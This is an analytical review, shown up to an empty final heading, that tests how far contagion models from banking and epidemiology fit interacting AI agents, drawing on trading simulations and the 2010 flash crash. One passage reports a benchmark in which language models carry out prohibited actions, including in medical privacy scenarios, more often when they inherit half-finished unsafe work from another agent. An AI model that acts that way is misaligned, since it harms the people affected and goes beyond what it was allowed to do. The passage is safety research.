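# Limits of the contagion analogy for interacting AI agents

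## How contagion models work and what they assume

AI agents are AI systems that take actions through tools or accounts, with little human direction at each step. As more organisations run them, agents with different owners have begun to interact, and researchers who study the risks of these interactions have borrowed much of their vocabulary from finance and epidemiology. They write of contagion, cascades (chains of failures in which each causes the next) and flash crashes (very fast falls in market prices followed by a quick recovery). "Systemic risk", the risk that a whole system stops working rather than just one part, also comes from finance. The idea is roughly that a fault in one agent could spread through a population of linked agents as a disease spreads through a town or a default through a banking system.

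Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list "network effects" among seven risk factors in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, citing power blackouts and flash crashes as precedents. They expect networks of agents to be faster and more densely linked than today's networks of people, and larger because software is quick to copy. Errors could then travel along chains of agents that hand work to each other. Separately, they warn that many agents will probably run on a few similar underlying models and so share the same flaws.

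Two later taxonomies cover similar topics. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments by how much governance the agents share, from a single organisation's internal system to the open internet. They warn of failures between agents that no single organisation's controls can address. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, include a scenario in which trading agents on an electricity grid herd, setting aside their own information to follow what others do. They are also more cautious about the analogy than most, writing that the collapse of a financial system has an interaction structure that probably occurs in no other domain.

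Discussions of contagion among agents tend to conflate three claims: that agents fail together, that failure passes from one agent to another, and that the result would be a crisis. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. In the strict sense, contagion occurs when a failure passes through a link from one party to another that would otherwise have been sound. Common exposure means that many parties fail together because the same shock or flaw hits them all, not because one passes its failure to another. For example, if ten banks hold the same mortgage bonds and the bonds become worthless, all ten may fail on the same afternoon without any of them having harmed another. A fire sale requires both a common holding and a harmful action by one party, whose forced selling lowers the asset's price and so hurts the other holders. The distinction matters in practice because cutting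 the links between parties stops contagion but does nothing about a flaw they all share.

### A failing bank and a spreading claim

The simplest financial model uses a balance-sheet link, which is a debt or holding that causes one firm a loss when another fails. Anyone with the accounts can calculate that loss. Suppose bank B has equity of 5 (what its owners would keep after it paid all its debts) and has lent 8 to bank A, which fails. If B recovers 40% of the loan, it loses 4.8 and barely survives. If it recovers 25%, it loses 6 and fails too. Upper (2011), in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, gives the general rule that a lender fails when its exposure times the loss rate exceeds its equity. If B fails, researchers add up each remaining bank's losses from A and B, compare the total with that bank's equity, and repeat the process until no more banks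 fail.

B's tipping point is a loss rate of 62.5%, but the loss rate is the only number in the calculation that nobody knows beforehand. Upper describes two past bank failures. Creditors of Herstatt, a German bank that collapsed in 1974, had recovered 72% of their claims by 1999. When BCCI failed, press reports suggested that creditors expected to lose almost everything, but they eventually got about half back. B would have failed at the loss rate BCCI's creditors expected, but at the actual rate it would have lost 4 and survived.

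The central quantity in an epidemic model is the reproduction number, the average number of further cases that one case causes. For a false claim spreading among AI agents, a simple version multiplies the contacts a misled agent makes per hour by the chance that a contacted agent adopts the claim, and by the hours until somebody corrects that agent. With ten contacts an hour, a 2% chance of adoption and four hours until correction, the reproduction number is 10 × 0.02 × 4 = 0.8, and the claim dies out after about five cases on average, including the original. With a 5% chance of adoption, the reproduction number is 2. Cases then double with each generation, reaching about a thousand in the tenth, as long as enough agents have not yet met the claim.

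Caccioli (2025), in *Understanding Financial Contagion*, a review of network models, notes that finance took the word "contagion" from epidemiology and shows that the epidemic threshold also applies to bank failures. A chain of failures is certain to end if each failed bank brings down fewer than one other on average, and may continue if the average is more than one, though it can still die out early by chance. Because real banks differ in size and holdings, modellers replace the single average with a table of the probabilities that each bank's failure brings down each other bank. The table's largest eigenvalue then serves as the reproduction number. Filling in such a table for AI agents would require knowing which agents deal with each other, which is itself hard to find out.

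Contagion also depends on network topology, the pattern of who is linked to whom and how strongly. In Gai and Kapadia's model (*Contagion in Financial Networks*, 2008), each bank spreads a fixed amount of lending evenly over its borrowers. With very few links, a failure stays local. With more links, the banks that a single default could topple begin to form a connected cluster, and one failure can bring down the whole cluster. With many more, each loan is so small that hardly any bank would fail because of one default. Large cascades are then rare, but one that does start reaches almost every bank. Gai and Kapadia call this "robust-yet-fragile" and warn that a system's survival of past large shocks is a poor guide to its future. For the same reason, the lack of major cascades among AI agents so far may be weak evidence that they will remain rare or contained.

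### Where a message differs from a debt

A loan caps the lender's loss in advance, so B cannot lose more than 8 on its loan to A. A message sets no such limit. The same false claim may have no effect on an agent that has no use for it and may lead another to delete a customer database. This difference makes spread neither more nor less likely, but it means a modeller cannot work out from records who would fail next and has to measure or guess the chance of adoption.

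A false message is copied in full to every agent that receives it, which makes spread among agents more likely. By contrast, Haldane and May point out in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* that a failed bank's losses are in effect split among its creditors, so each round of defaults is weaker than the one before. If a bank fails owing 12 and repays nothing, four equal creditors lose 3 each and twelve lose 1 each. Extra links therefore protect banks, up to a point, by dividing the loss among more creditors, whereas in the epidemic formula extra contacts raise the reproduction number in direct proportion. The formula leaves out that extra contacts can also carry the correction. Speed also makes spread more likely. At a hundred contacts an hour and a 5% chance of adoption, a correction after two hours still leaves a reproduction number of 10.

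Unlike a bank, which cannot refuse a loss once its borrower has defaulted, an agent can check a claim against another source and reject it, which makes spread less likely. In the example that grows, a check that catches more than half of the false claims an agent would otherwise have adopted brings the number below 1. Upper observes that when banks try to protect themselves before a default, by cutting credit lines or declining to renew loans, they add to the pressure on the struggling bank and may bring on its failure. An agent that ignores a doubtful message usually does the sender no such harm, an advantage that gets less notice. However, all of this assumes that agents' checks fail independently. Where many agents run on one model, a claim that gets past one check may get past most of them.

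Operators can also reset agents, or patch thousands of copies at once. The nearest thing in banking is a government rescue. Quick correction lowers the chance of spread, and in the growing example, correction in under two hours is enough to stop the growth. A reset is weaker than a patch, because an agent restored to an earlier state is as likely as before to accept the same claim and can pick it up again from a shared file. But the channel that delivers a patch can also deliver a fault to every copy. Hammond and colleagues mention a developer's update that inadvertently connects or disconnects a vast number of agents and applications. Checks between agents would not prevent the immediate damage from such an update, because it would be a case of common exposure.

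The theory does not determine which of these effects is stronger. It also does not establish how far a borrowed model can be relied on when so many of its parts differ from the original, a question banking researchers have already debated.

### The 2011 dispute over borrowed models

In a January 2011 article in *Nature*, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and Robert May, a zoologist at Oxford, applied models of food webs and disease networks to banks. They used the models to recommend larger reserves for "super-spreader" institutions whose failure would harm the most other institutions, more variety among banks, and internal barriers like firebreaks in a forest. They acknowledged that banking systems, unlike ecosystems, are not the survivors of long evolution, that governments keep intervening in finance, and that their models were deliberately oversimplified.

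One of the article's toy models covers common exposure, with no links between banks. It has five banks and five kinds of asset, and each asset has a 1% chance of falling far enough to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If every bank holds a different asset, each has a 1% chance of failing, and the chance that all five fail together is one in ten billion. If every bank holds the same even mix, each bank's chance of failing drops to about 26 in ten billion. But the banks are now identical, so that is also the chance that all five fail together, which is 26 times higher than when they held different assets. This seems to be the part of the article that transfers best to AI agents. Each user who picks the most reliable model makes a sensible choice, but the result is a population of agents with the same weak spots.

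*Nature* printed two replies in the same issue. The physicist Neil Johnson (Johnson, in *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*) had no quarrel with toy models as teaching aids. A paper plane shows how flight works, and everyday experience tells us where the likeness stops. In finance, he argued, intuition is too poor to do that policing, so anyone who wants to base policy on a toy model must first test it rigorously against data. Tiny changes in the assumptions, or in what counts as a node, a link or "infectious", can turn a stable system into an unstable one. He quoted the creators of one model that Haldane and May had used, who had themselves said that estimating its parameters for real markets "appears to be a non-trivial task". (One of them was Caccioli, who wrote the 2025 review.)

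Johnson's objection applies more strongly to AI agents than it did to banks. A bank is a definite thing with a charter and accounts, but if one model runs ten thousand customer-service agents, a modeller could draw one node or ten thousand. The modeller could also count an agent as infected when it repeats a false claim, or only when it acts on the claim. That choice affects the quantity varied in the epidemic example above, where a change from 2% to 5% made the outbreak double instead of dying out.

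Thomas Lux, an economist at Kiel, took the other side in *Network theory is sorely required*. He argued that the similarities worth taking seriously were structural, since the natural sciences give examples of very different systems that behave similarly because their patterns of connection are similar. Nobody, he wrote, was proposing to equate banks with predators and prey. Economists had modelled a "representative" bank or investor and overlooked the interactions between them, which was also why regulators had examined banks one at a time. Lux granted that existing models covered only some of the real links between banks, and he asked for empirical work on the rest and on how banks choose their connections. Both men wanted data, but they differed over whether to consider the analogy before the data arrive. For AI agents, a reasonable answer is that researchers can use the analogy to decide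 what to measure well before regulators can use it to decide what to require.

### How much contagion banks have shown

There is limited evidence that one bank's failure causes others to fail through the debts between them. Upper, who surveyed more than fifteen simulation studies of lending between banks, knew of no bank that had failed because of losses on loans to other banks, though the Herstatt collapse arguably came close to causing one to fail. He found that the vast majority of banking crises followed shocks that hit several banks at the same time. Lux wrote that the 2008 default of the investment bank Lehman Brothers set off a domino effect that brought the financial system to the verge of collapse, but no major institution failed from its direct exposure to Lehman.

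Simulation results vary by country. In studies of Belgium, Italy and the United Kingdom, contagion destroyed between 16% and 20% of the banking system's assets in the worst case, while studies of Sweden, Hungary and Switzerland found little contagion. For Germany, the worst case was about three quarters of all assets, which fell to 15% once the modellers allowed for guarantees from the state and other banks. Upper's main criticism is that the banks in these models don't react as their borrowers get into trouble. He also cautions that real cases may be missing because governments stepped in first. Of 104 bank failures in one older study, almost three quarters involved a bailout of some kind. The lack of real cases is therefore weaker evidence against contagion than it first appears.

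Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, compare the probability that one bank's failure brings down a given group of banks with the probability that separate shocks to their own assets bring them all down. In their example, a bank at the centre of the network has a net worth of 10 and owes 10 to each of four small banks, which each have a net worth of 5. The bank at the centre must lose more than 80 of its outside assets to bring down the small banks, because only then do they get back less than half of what it owes them. Separate losses of 10 at the centre and 5 at each small bank, 30 in total, would wipe out the net worth of all five. If the probability of a loss falls exponentially with its size, the separate losses are much more likely than the single large one.

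They turn this into a general limit. For any bank, the limit is its net worth multiplied by the share of its debts owed to other financial firms, and then by one less than its ratio of outside assets to net worth. The bank's failure cannot, through unpaid debts alone, bring down a group of banks whose combined net worth exceeds this limit. In the example the limit is 40 and the four small banks have a combined net worth of only 20, so contagion is possible, though improbable. Among the 50 largest European banks in the stress-test data they used, the multiplier applied to net worth averaged 3.2. The limit holds for any network topology and any distribution of shocks. The comparison of probabilities is less robust, because where very large losses are not so rare, a single huge shock can become the more likely cause of the group's failure, unless the banks' own shocks also tend to arrive together.

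Caccioli, who is more favorable to network models, also reports that models of interbank lending typically produce little contagion once researchers fit them to real data. Writers on AI agents who cite banking as proof that one failure in a linked system sets off others are relying on a mechanism that banking researchers have had trouble finding.

### Losses without a loan

The defenders' best reply is that loans were never the main channel. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, debts of 95 and equity of 5, and aims to keep its assets at twenty times its equity. If prices fall by 1%, its assets drop to 99 and its equity to 4, so it has to sell 19 to bring its assets down to the new target of 80. The sale pushes prices down further and hurts every other holder of those assets, including banks that have never dealt with the seller, and some of them must then sell too. Caccioli calls this indirect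 contagion. He reports that banks that sell early to protect themselves make the system less stable than banks that hold on to their assets, and that across studies of banking systems, common holdings seem to have a larger effect than interbank lending.

Haldane and May also point out that losses on loans shrink as creditors divide them, while losses from falling prices grow as more banks fail. In a study of Austrian banks, Caccioli and co-authors found that interbank loans and common holdings need not cause large cascades separately, but together could make the system unstable when the banks' other assets were similar enough. Glasserman and Young acknowledge that their results concern simple domino effects, and that large losses require something more, such as fire sales or a collapse of confidence. They cite an estimate that only about a third of the losses from counterparties' credit trouble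 in the 2007–2009 crisis came from defaults, and the rest from markdowns as borrowers came to look less safe.

The fact that AI agents owe each other no money therefore does not refute the analogy. Two agents with no contract and no exchange of messages could still harm each other through a price, or perhaps through computing capacity that both need. But the analogy to a fire sale requires two conditions. Something, usually debt, must compel the seller to act, and the sale must worsen a quantity on which all the other participants depend. Agents that trade with borrowed money meet both conditions literally. For agents that book travel or write code, a defender of the analogy still has to identify the shared quantity and the pressure that would make the other agents react to it.

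## Experiments and simulations with AI agents

Most of the evidence on how failures spread among AI agents comes from laboratory games and simulated markets, because data on deployed agents are scarce. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, point out that adoption is at an early stage and that its effects on whole markets have yet to appear. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, adds that data on agents' trades do not yet exist at scale. A simulation also lets a researcher run the same market twice, with and without a false news story, which no real market allows. But the researcher has to decide in advance what the agents see, whom they affect and how far a sale moves the price, and some of the results below depend heavily on those decisions.

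### Following the crowd

In the best-known experiment on herding among language models, Hansen and Lee (2025, first version) had four models play a trading game that 32 finance professionals in London had played for a 2009 study. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades and the current price, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A market maker adjusts the price after each trade.

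The models did not herd in either of the two versions of the game. In the first, everyone knows there is news about the asset, so the price reflects all earlier trades and a trader always does best to follow the hint. The models bought on a good hint and sold on a bad one in 61% of decisions, against 46% for the professionals. In the second, the market maker thinks news is unlikely and moves the price too slowly, so a trader sometimes does better to ignore the hint and copy the crowd. Here the models followed their hints in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%.

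This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the models mostly avoided herding by failing to account for the other traders' decisions. In one round, after four purchases and one sale, the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 on a good hint and 30 on a bad one, as if nobody had traded. The correct values were 96 and 83, both above the price, so buying was right on either hint.

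Hansen and Lee then told the models when herding would be profitable. In the slow-price version, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A firm that tunes its trading agents for profit would presumably push them toward such herding, although no real trader gets such clear advice on when to copy others. The original result therefore seems to describe untuned models better than the agents a bank would deploy.

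One variation is relevant to common exposure instead. Hansen and Lee changed the colors of the hints from white and blue to red for good news and green for bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision wrong, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved as before. If every trader in a market had relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they would all have made the same mistake at the same time without copying anyone.

In *AI and Financial Stability*, a set of comments on the paper, Liu doubts that the experiment can be mapped onto real markets. Almost everything an AI system reads is public, so it is unclear what its private information would be or what would count as not herding. The human results date from before 2009. Professionals may well use AI alongside their own judgment instead of handing decisions to it. Liu also suggests that the models may avoid herding because the finance professionals who help train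 them have taught them to.

The point about private information seems the most serious. Agents that have no private information to ignore cannot herd in the strict sense. When they all trade the same way on the same public news, the problem is their common exposure to that news.

### A run on a fund

The traders in that game could not force each other to sell. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies a situation closer to a fire sale, in which every investor who leaves a fund harms those who stay. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can choose to leave early. An investor who leaves receives 1, but the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to make that payment. Those who stay share what is left, multiplied by a return that depends on the state of the economy.

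Suppose the return is 1.2. If nobody leaves, staying pays 1.2. If 20 others leave, the fund has 25 left for 30 investors, so staying pays 25/30 × 1.2 = 1, the same as leaving. If all 29 others leave, staying pays only about 0.79. An investor should therefore leave if it expects more than 20 others to do so. For any return between 1 and about 1.5, everybody staying and everybody leaving are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what investors expect each other to do.

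Anand and colleagues filled the 30 places with separate copies of DeepSeek's R1 model, all with the same instructions. The copies all left when the return was below 1 and all stayed when it was high. They split in the middle range, where they correctly worked out how many departures would make staying a bad choice but expected different things of the others. Some copies assumed that everyone would settle on the best outcome, some assumed that everyone would play safe, and some prepared for the worst case. When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the state of the economy, they all adopted the same kind of rule, leaving if the estimate fell below a cutoff.

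Anand and colleagues compared language models with investors that ran on Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a score for each action and increasingly picks the one with the higher score. When they gave the fund a chance of losing everything while keeping its average return the same, the language models barely changed their behaviour, but the Q-learning investors learned to leave even when staying was clearly better on average. Each total loss lowered the score for staying, so the program tried staying less often and had few chances to correct the score.

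The harm to those who stay is built into the rules of this game, so the experiment tests only whether agents would trigger it. Whether they did depended on the type of AI, which makes it hard to assign one contagion rate to "AI agents" as a group. The experiment also shows that agents with the same model and instructions don't always act alike. This is some evidence against the worry about shared models, though Anand and colleagues tested only one language model.

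### Agents that err together

How much does it matter if agents are only partly alike? Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, answer with a formula. They split each agent's trade into a part that responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a remainder. If N agents have remainders with variance s, and the average correlation between any two of them is r, the variance of the average remainder is

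Var = (1 − r)s/N + rs

The first term shrinks as more agents join, because their independent quirks cancel out, but the term rs stays the same. With s = 1 and 100 agents, the variance of the average is 0.01 if r = 0 and 0.505 if r = 0.5. With r = 0.5, even 10,000 agents would only lower the variance to about 0.5. This happens even if the agents have no links with each other, so the formula describes the effect of common exposure alone.

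To estimate r, Ross and colleagues put seven models through 64 trading scenarios with varying prices, trends and analyst opinions. About half the variance of a single model would remain however many models traded, which puts r near 0.5. More capable models were more alike, while sharing a provider made no detectable difference to how alike they were. The capability result rests on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so it needs repeating with more models.

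Correlation did no harm in itself. Ross and colleagues next simulated a market with one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language models, using one model at a time. The more random traders they replaced, the more closely the price followed the true value. The agents' agreement helped because they were making the same correct trade.

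The researchers then gave all the agents eight pieces of commentary per round, each claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. With only language models in the market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas all three had done so every time when the commentary was mixed and generic.

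Ross and colleagues place their work closest to common exposure, which seems right because they supplied the false claim to everyone. The experiment therefore measures how much damage a shared falsehood does, not whether it would have spread from one agent to another. Blocking messages between agents would not have helped.

### When the whole market sells

Ross and colleagues suspect that using more providers would not solve the problem. Kohli reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Kohli simulated agents that manage clients' savings in a market of 20 US stocks. The agents follow fixed rules and contain no language model, but Kohli took the correlation between their views on which stocks will do well from Ross and colleagues' estimate. Many agents also have automatic risk controls. Half of them reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve their holdings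 once a client has lost more than 15%.

Kohli first assumed that one provider serves about 80% of the agents, which matches one company's share of consumer chatbot use in September 2026. The agents' views are then about as varied as those of two independent investors, no matter how many clients they serve. Splitting the agents equally among ten providers changed the size of the worst market-wide sell-offs by only 0.2%, well within the margin of error. This is because shared views mostly lead agents to swap one stock for another, while market-wide selling comes from the risk controls, which react to the same signal on the same day. Kohli cut the worst sell-offs by 63% by spreading trades over five days, varying the controls' settings between agents and capping the agents' share of daily trading when their combined flow became large.

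This partly explains why shared views look worse in Ross and colleagues' results. Their market has a single asset, so agents have no other asset to swap it for, and every shared opinion moves the whole market.

In Kohli's model, having more providers does help if one of them fails, but it helps very little if they all receive the same false signal. A false signal to the provider with 80% of the agents pushed the market down by 1.05%, while the same signal to one of ten equal providers pushed it down by 0.19%. When the signal reached every provider, the market fell by between 1.2% and 1.3% under either arrangement.

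Kohli replays past crises with AI agents added to the market. With agents holding 10% of the market, the 2020 crash deepens by about 8.58 percentage points, from a fall of 39.7% to one of roughly 48%. The 1998 crisis deepens by 2.53 percentage points. The slower declines of 2008 and 2022 get no deeper, because the agents sell early and buy back before the bottom.

Readers will probably give the 2020 figure more weight than it deserves. Kohli started from that year's actual returns, which already reflect any automatic selling at the time. The model also leaves out investors who would anticipate the agents' selling and might soften the fall by buying or worsen it by selling first.

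The agents in this model seem mostly to sell together rather than set off further sales, as in a fire sale. Kohli's index for forecasting the worst sell-offs worked just as well without the term for agents reacting to price falls that they had caused themselves. But this result depends on the assumption that each additional sale moves the price less than the one before. When Kohli assumed instead that every sale moves the price equally and gave all the agents risk controls, the worst sell-offs grew from 308 to 1,052 basis points as the agents' share of the market rose from 5% to 20%. Johnson's warning about small changes in a model's assumptions applies closely here.

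In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) found a much stronger effect through the price. They recorded how three language models traded a single position, then had hundreds of simulated agents make the same decisions in one market. When 400 agents sold in response to falling prices, a crash the size of the 2010 one deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. Each sale lowered the price that the other agents were reacting to, so harm could pass between them. However, the simulation does not separate this effect from the agents' common reaction to the original fall.

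In another test, a single fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, a case of common exposure. Each agent sold its whole position in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Automatic halts and firm loss limits outside the language model removed both effects. As in Kohli's model, the effective remedies limited how the agents trade and required no change to what they believe.

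### Errors passed between agents

The agents in these markets affected one another only through prices, if at all. Agents that work in teams also exchange messages and unfinished work, which comes closer to the epidemic model. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of six such systems, most of which were trying to answer research questions. The typical run went wrong about a fifth of the way through. From there to the visible failure, the error passed through a median of five recorded steps (range two to eight).

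A step here means that an agent reused something wrong, possibly its own earlier mistake, so the figure does not count infected agents. The common path did cross between agents, though. One agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. In ten runs, the managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task, and the agents that were supposed to answer the original question never saw it.

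Agents can check a claim before they act on it, but these runs suggest that they often don't. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of them. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the error.

These results call for caution, partly because Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate the runs and have not yet had people annotate a sample for comparison. People had separately marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the model placed the start of the error within one step of it 59% of the time. The study also covered only failures, so it leaves out errors that an agent caught in time, and the share of errors that die out is unknown. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system,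 so the study shows errors moving within a team but cannot show them moving between organisations.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested one link in such a chain. Their benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, comes from a Tencent security laboratory and has 20 workplace scenarios in areas such as refunds, medical privacy and software releases. The researchers gave each model every scenario in three forms: as a normal task, as a direct request to do something harmful, and as unfinished unsafe work inherited from another agent. They produced the unsafe work for the test, and counted harm only when the model carried out a prohibited action. The main results cover four models.

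| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Inheritance accounts for only part of the jump from 0–5% to 40–95%. Qwen carried out the harmful action in 90% of cases when asked directly, so inheriting the work added only 5 percentage points. For the other three models, it added between 30 and 45. This is reasonable evidence that a model's refusal of a harmful request is a poor predictor of what it will do when it inherits the same harmful task half-finished from a colleague. The percentages are rough because they come from 20 scenarios, each run once.

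Wu and colleagues say that their results show susceptibility, not an outbreak. No agent in the test passed the unsafe work on to a third agent. To estimate the reproduction number, researchers would also need to know how many other agents an affected agent reaches before someone stops it. The benchmark cannot measure this in real use because the researchers arrange every contact themselves. If 40% of recipients took up the unsafe work and passed it on, an affected agent would have to reach more than 2.5 others for the spread to grow, while at 95% it would have to reach just over one.

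The starting rate is just as uncertain. A model that does no harm in 20 normal tasks could still have a true rate of almost 14%, and a rate far too low to show up in 20 tasks could produce frequent incidents among millions of agents. Recovery times are missing too. Some of the runs without harm ended in a refusal or a safe solution, but others ended because the agent stalled or ran out of time, so these harmless runs do not measure how quickly agents return to safe behaviour. Wu and colleagues conclude that estimating outbreak risk would require starting rates, contacts, onward spread and recovery times from the same deployment.

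## The 2010 flash crash as a guide to AI agents

Hammond and colleagues cite flash crashes as a precedent for failures among AI agents, and Wang and Saxena used the size of the best-known one, on 6 May 2010, as a benchmark for their simulation. None of the programs trading that day contained a language model, but the crash was a real event that happened at machine speed, and investigators could examine the trading records.

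On 30 September 2010, staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released their joint findings. These are one of three documents in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The main academic study is *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, who had confidential records of every trade in the futures contract where the trouble started.

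### Thirty-six minutes

US markets were already nervous that day. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, attributes this largely to worsening economic news from Europe. By mid-afternoon, sellers were struggling to find buyers. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used a program that was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

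The early buyers included fast trading firms and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the matching shares or funds, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Standing buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The E-mini had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and the Dow was soon about 9% below the previous day's close.

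At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then reopened the market with an auction. Prices steadied and began to rise. Many shares and funds kept falling, partly because small investors had left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price drops to a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08, 36 minutes after the program started, the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop.

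### What the fast traders did

In the regulators' account, the fast traders first bought from the selling program and then, shortly before the pause, sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. They also traded heavily with one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program set its pace by volume, so this trading could speed up its selling. If 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next was 2,700. If firms doubled that volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the target doubled to 5,400, even though no new investor had arrived to buy them.

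Kirilenko and colleagues studied more than 15,000 accounts over four days, ending with the day of the crash. Among the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little, they classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, as market makers. The market makers' trading changed during the crash, but statistical tests detected no change in how the high-frequency traders traded. Their holdings rose and fell with the price, second by second, much as they had on the three days before.

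Even on the days before the crash, fast traders did about 55% of the active selling that used up the last 100 contracts before a price dropped, compared with 34% of active selling in general. They were good at taking the last offers to buy at the old price before slower traders could withdraw them. When there are plenty of buyers, this costs the slower traders a little money. On 6 May, with few buyers left, the same behaviour coincided with a steep fall. Perhaps the study's most useful lesson for anyone testing AI agents is that an agent can behave in a crisis exactly as it did in testing and still do far more harm, because the market around it has changed.

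In a 2011 draft of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The later version avoids causal claims about the link between these traders' holdings and prices, since each affects the other.

### A dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected to the focus on the fund's order, pointing out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the order ran. The exchange had an interest in defending its market, and volume is a poor measure here because it counts the same contract each time it changes hands. It is better to compare the order with what the intermediaries were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a twelfth of the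 order.

Researchers also disagree about how the program sold. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that it only placed orders that waited for a buyer, which would make it a less likely cause of the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's own trades, found that half its orders were market orders, which execute immediately. They also suspect that the normal price link between the E-mini and the matching stock fund broke down. Easley and co-authors found abnormal order flow in the hours before the crash, so the market may have been fragile well before 2:32.

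In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing, the next year, but how much his orders mattered on 6 May is still disputed. Chilton concluded in 2010 that there was "no one culprit". That still seems right, and it is a reason to be wary of any account that blames the crash on algorithms alone.

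### Spread through a price

The programs affected each other because every trade moved a price that the others were tracking. The fund's program did not pass false information or faulty instructions to the fast traders, so the programs did not infect one another, and most of the software seems to have done what its owners built it to do. Harm did pass between parties, as in a fire sale, although the seller was hedging by choice and no lender was forcing it to sell.

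The stop-loss orders came closest to a cascade. Each sale lowers the price, which may set off the next order, and the average number of further orders that one order sets off works as a reproduction number. This number depends heavily on how many contracts buyers are waiting to buy. Suppose they want 500 at each price, roughly the average at the best price that week. A stop-loss order to sell 100 then uses up a fifth of the demand at one price and probably sets off nothing. If buyers want only 20 at each price, the same order pushes the price down five steps and may set off every other stop-loss order along the way.

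The end of the crash is also hard to explain with an epidemic model. Nobody repaired or reset the fund's program, which kept running until about 2:51 and sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts while prices were rising. This selling was much like the selling that had accompanied the collapse a few minutes earlier, but it did no visible damage because buyers had come back.

### How far the likeness holds

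AI trading agents share most of the features that mattered in 2010. They watch a price that their own trades move, they may all try to sell when few others want to buy, and an exchange can halt their trading. They are probably slower than the fast traders of 2010, because a language model takes longer to produce a decision than a simple rule does, but they are much faster than a human committee.

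The flash crash is a poor match for agents that answer customers. If two airlines' agents misread the same refund rule, they may give thousands of passengers wrong answers within an hour. But neither airline's mistake makes the other's worse, so this is a case of common exposure rather than contagion.

Agents that write software fall somewhere in between. They share resources such as a code library that thousands of programs use, and a bad change to it can break those programs. This is contagion in the strict sense, and it follows a chain of dependence that engineers can at least partly map. A price fall immediately affects everyone who holds the asset, but a faulty library causes damage only where someone installs the new version. A shortage of reviewers is the closest equivalent to thin liquidity. A maintainer who can review 20 changes a day cannot keep up with 200. This would usually lead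 to a backlog or careless reviews. A spiral would require something more, such as agents that respond to delay by submitting the same change again.

Of the lessons from the flash crash, the power to halt everything applies least well to AI agents. All E-mini trading took place on one exchange, and a five-second pause there was followed by a recovery. US shares traded on many venues, where the most absurd prices appeared after the E-mini had steadied. A study by Madhavan, which Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that the funds with the most extreme prices had relatively fragmented trading. AI agents on the open internet resemble the stock market of that afternoon more than the futures market. A model provider could suspend its own service, but that would also stop agents halfway through useful work and would leave other providers' agents running.

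Exchanges could also cancel the worst trades afterward. A company can sometimes reverse a payment or restore a database from a backup, but it cannot undo the leak of a medical record. The crash therefore makes failures by agents that handle such records look easier to reverse than they are.

### What officials have warned of

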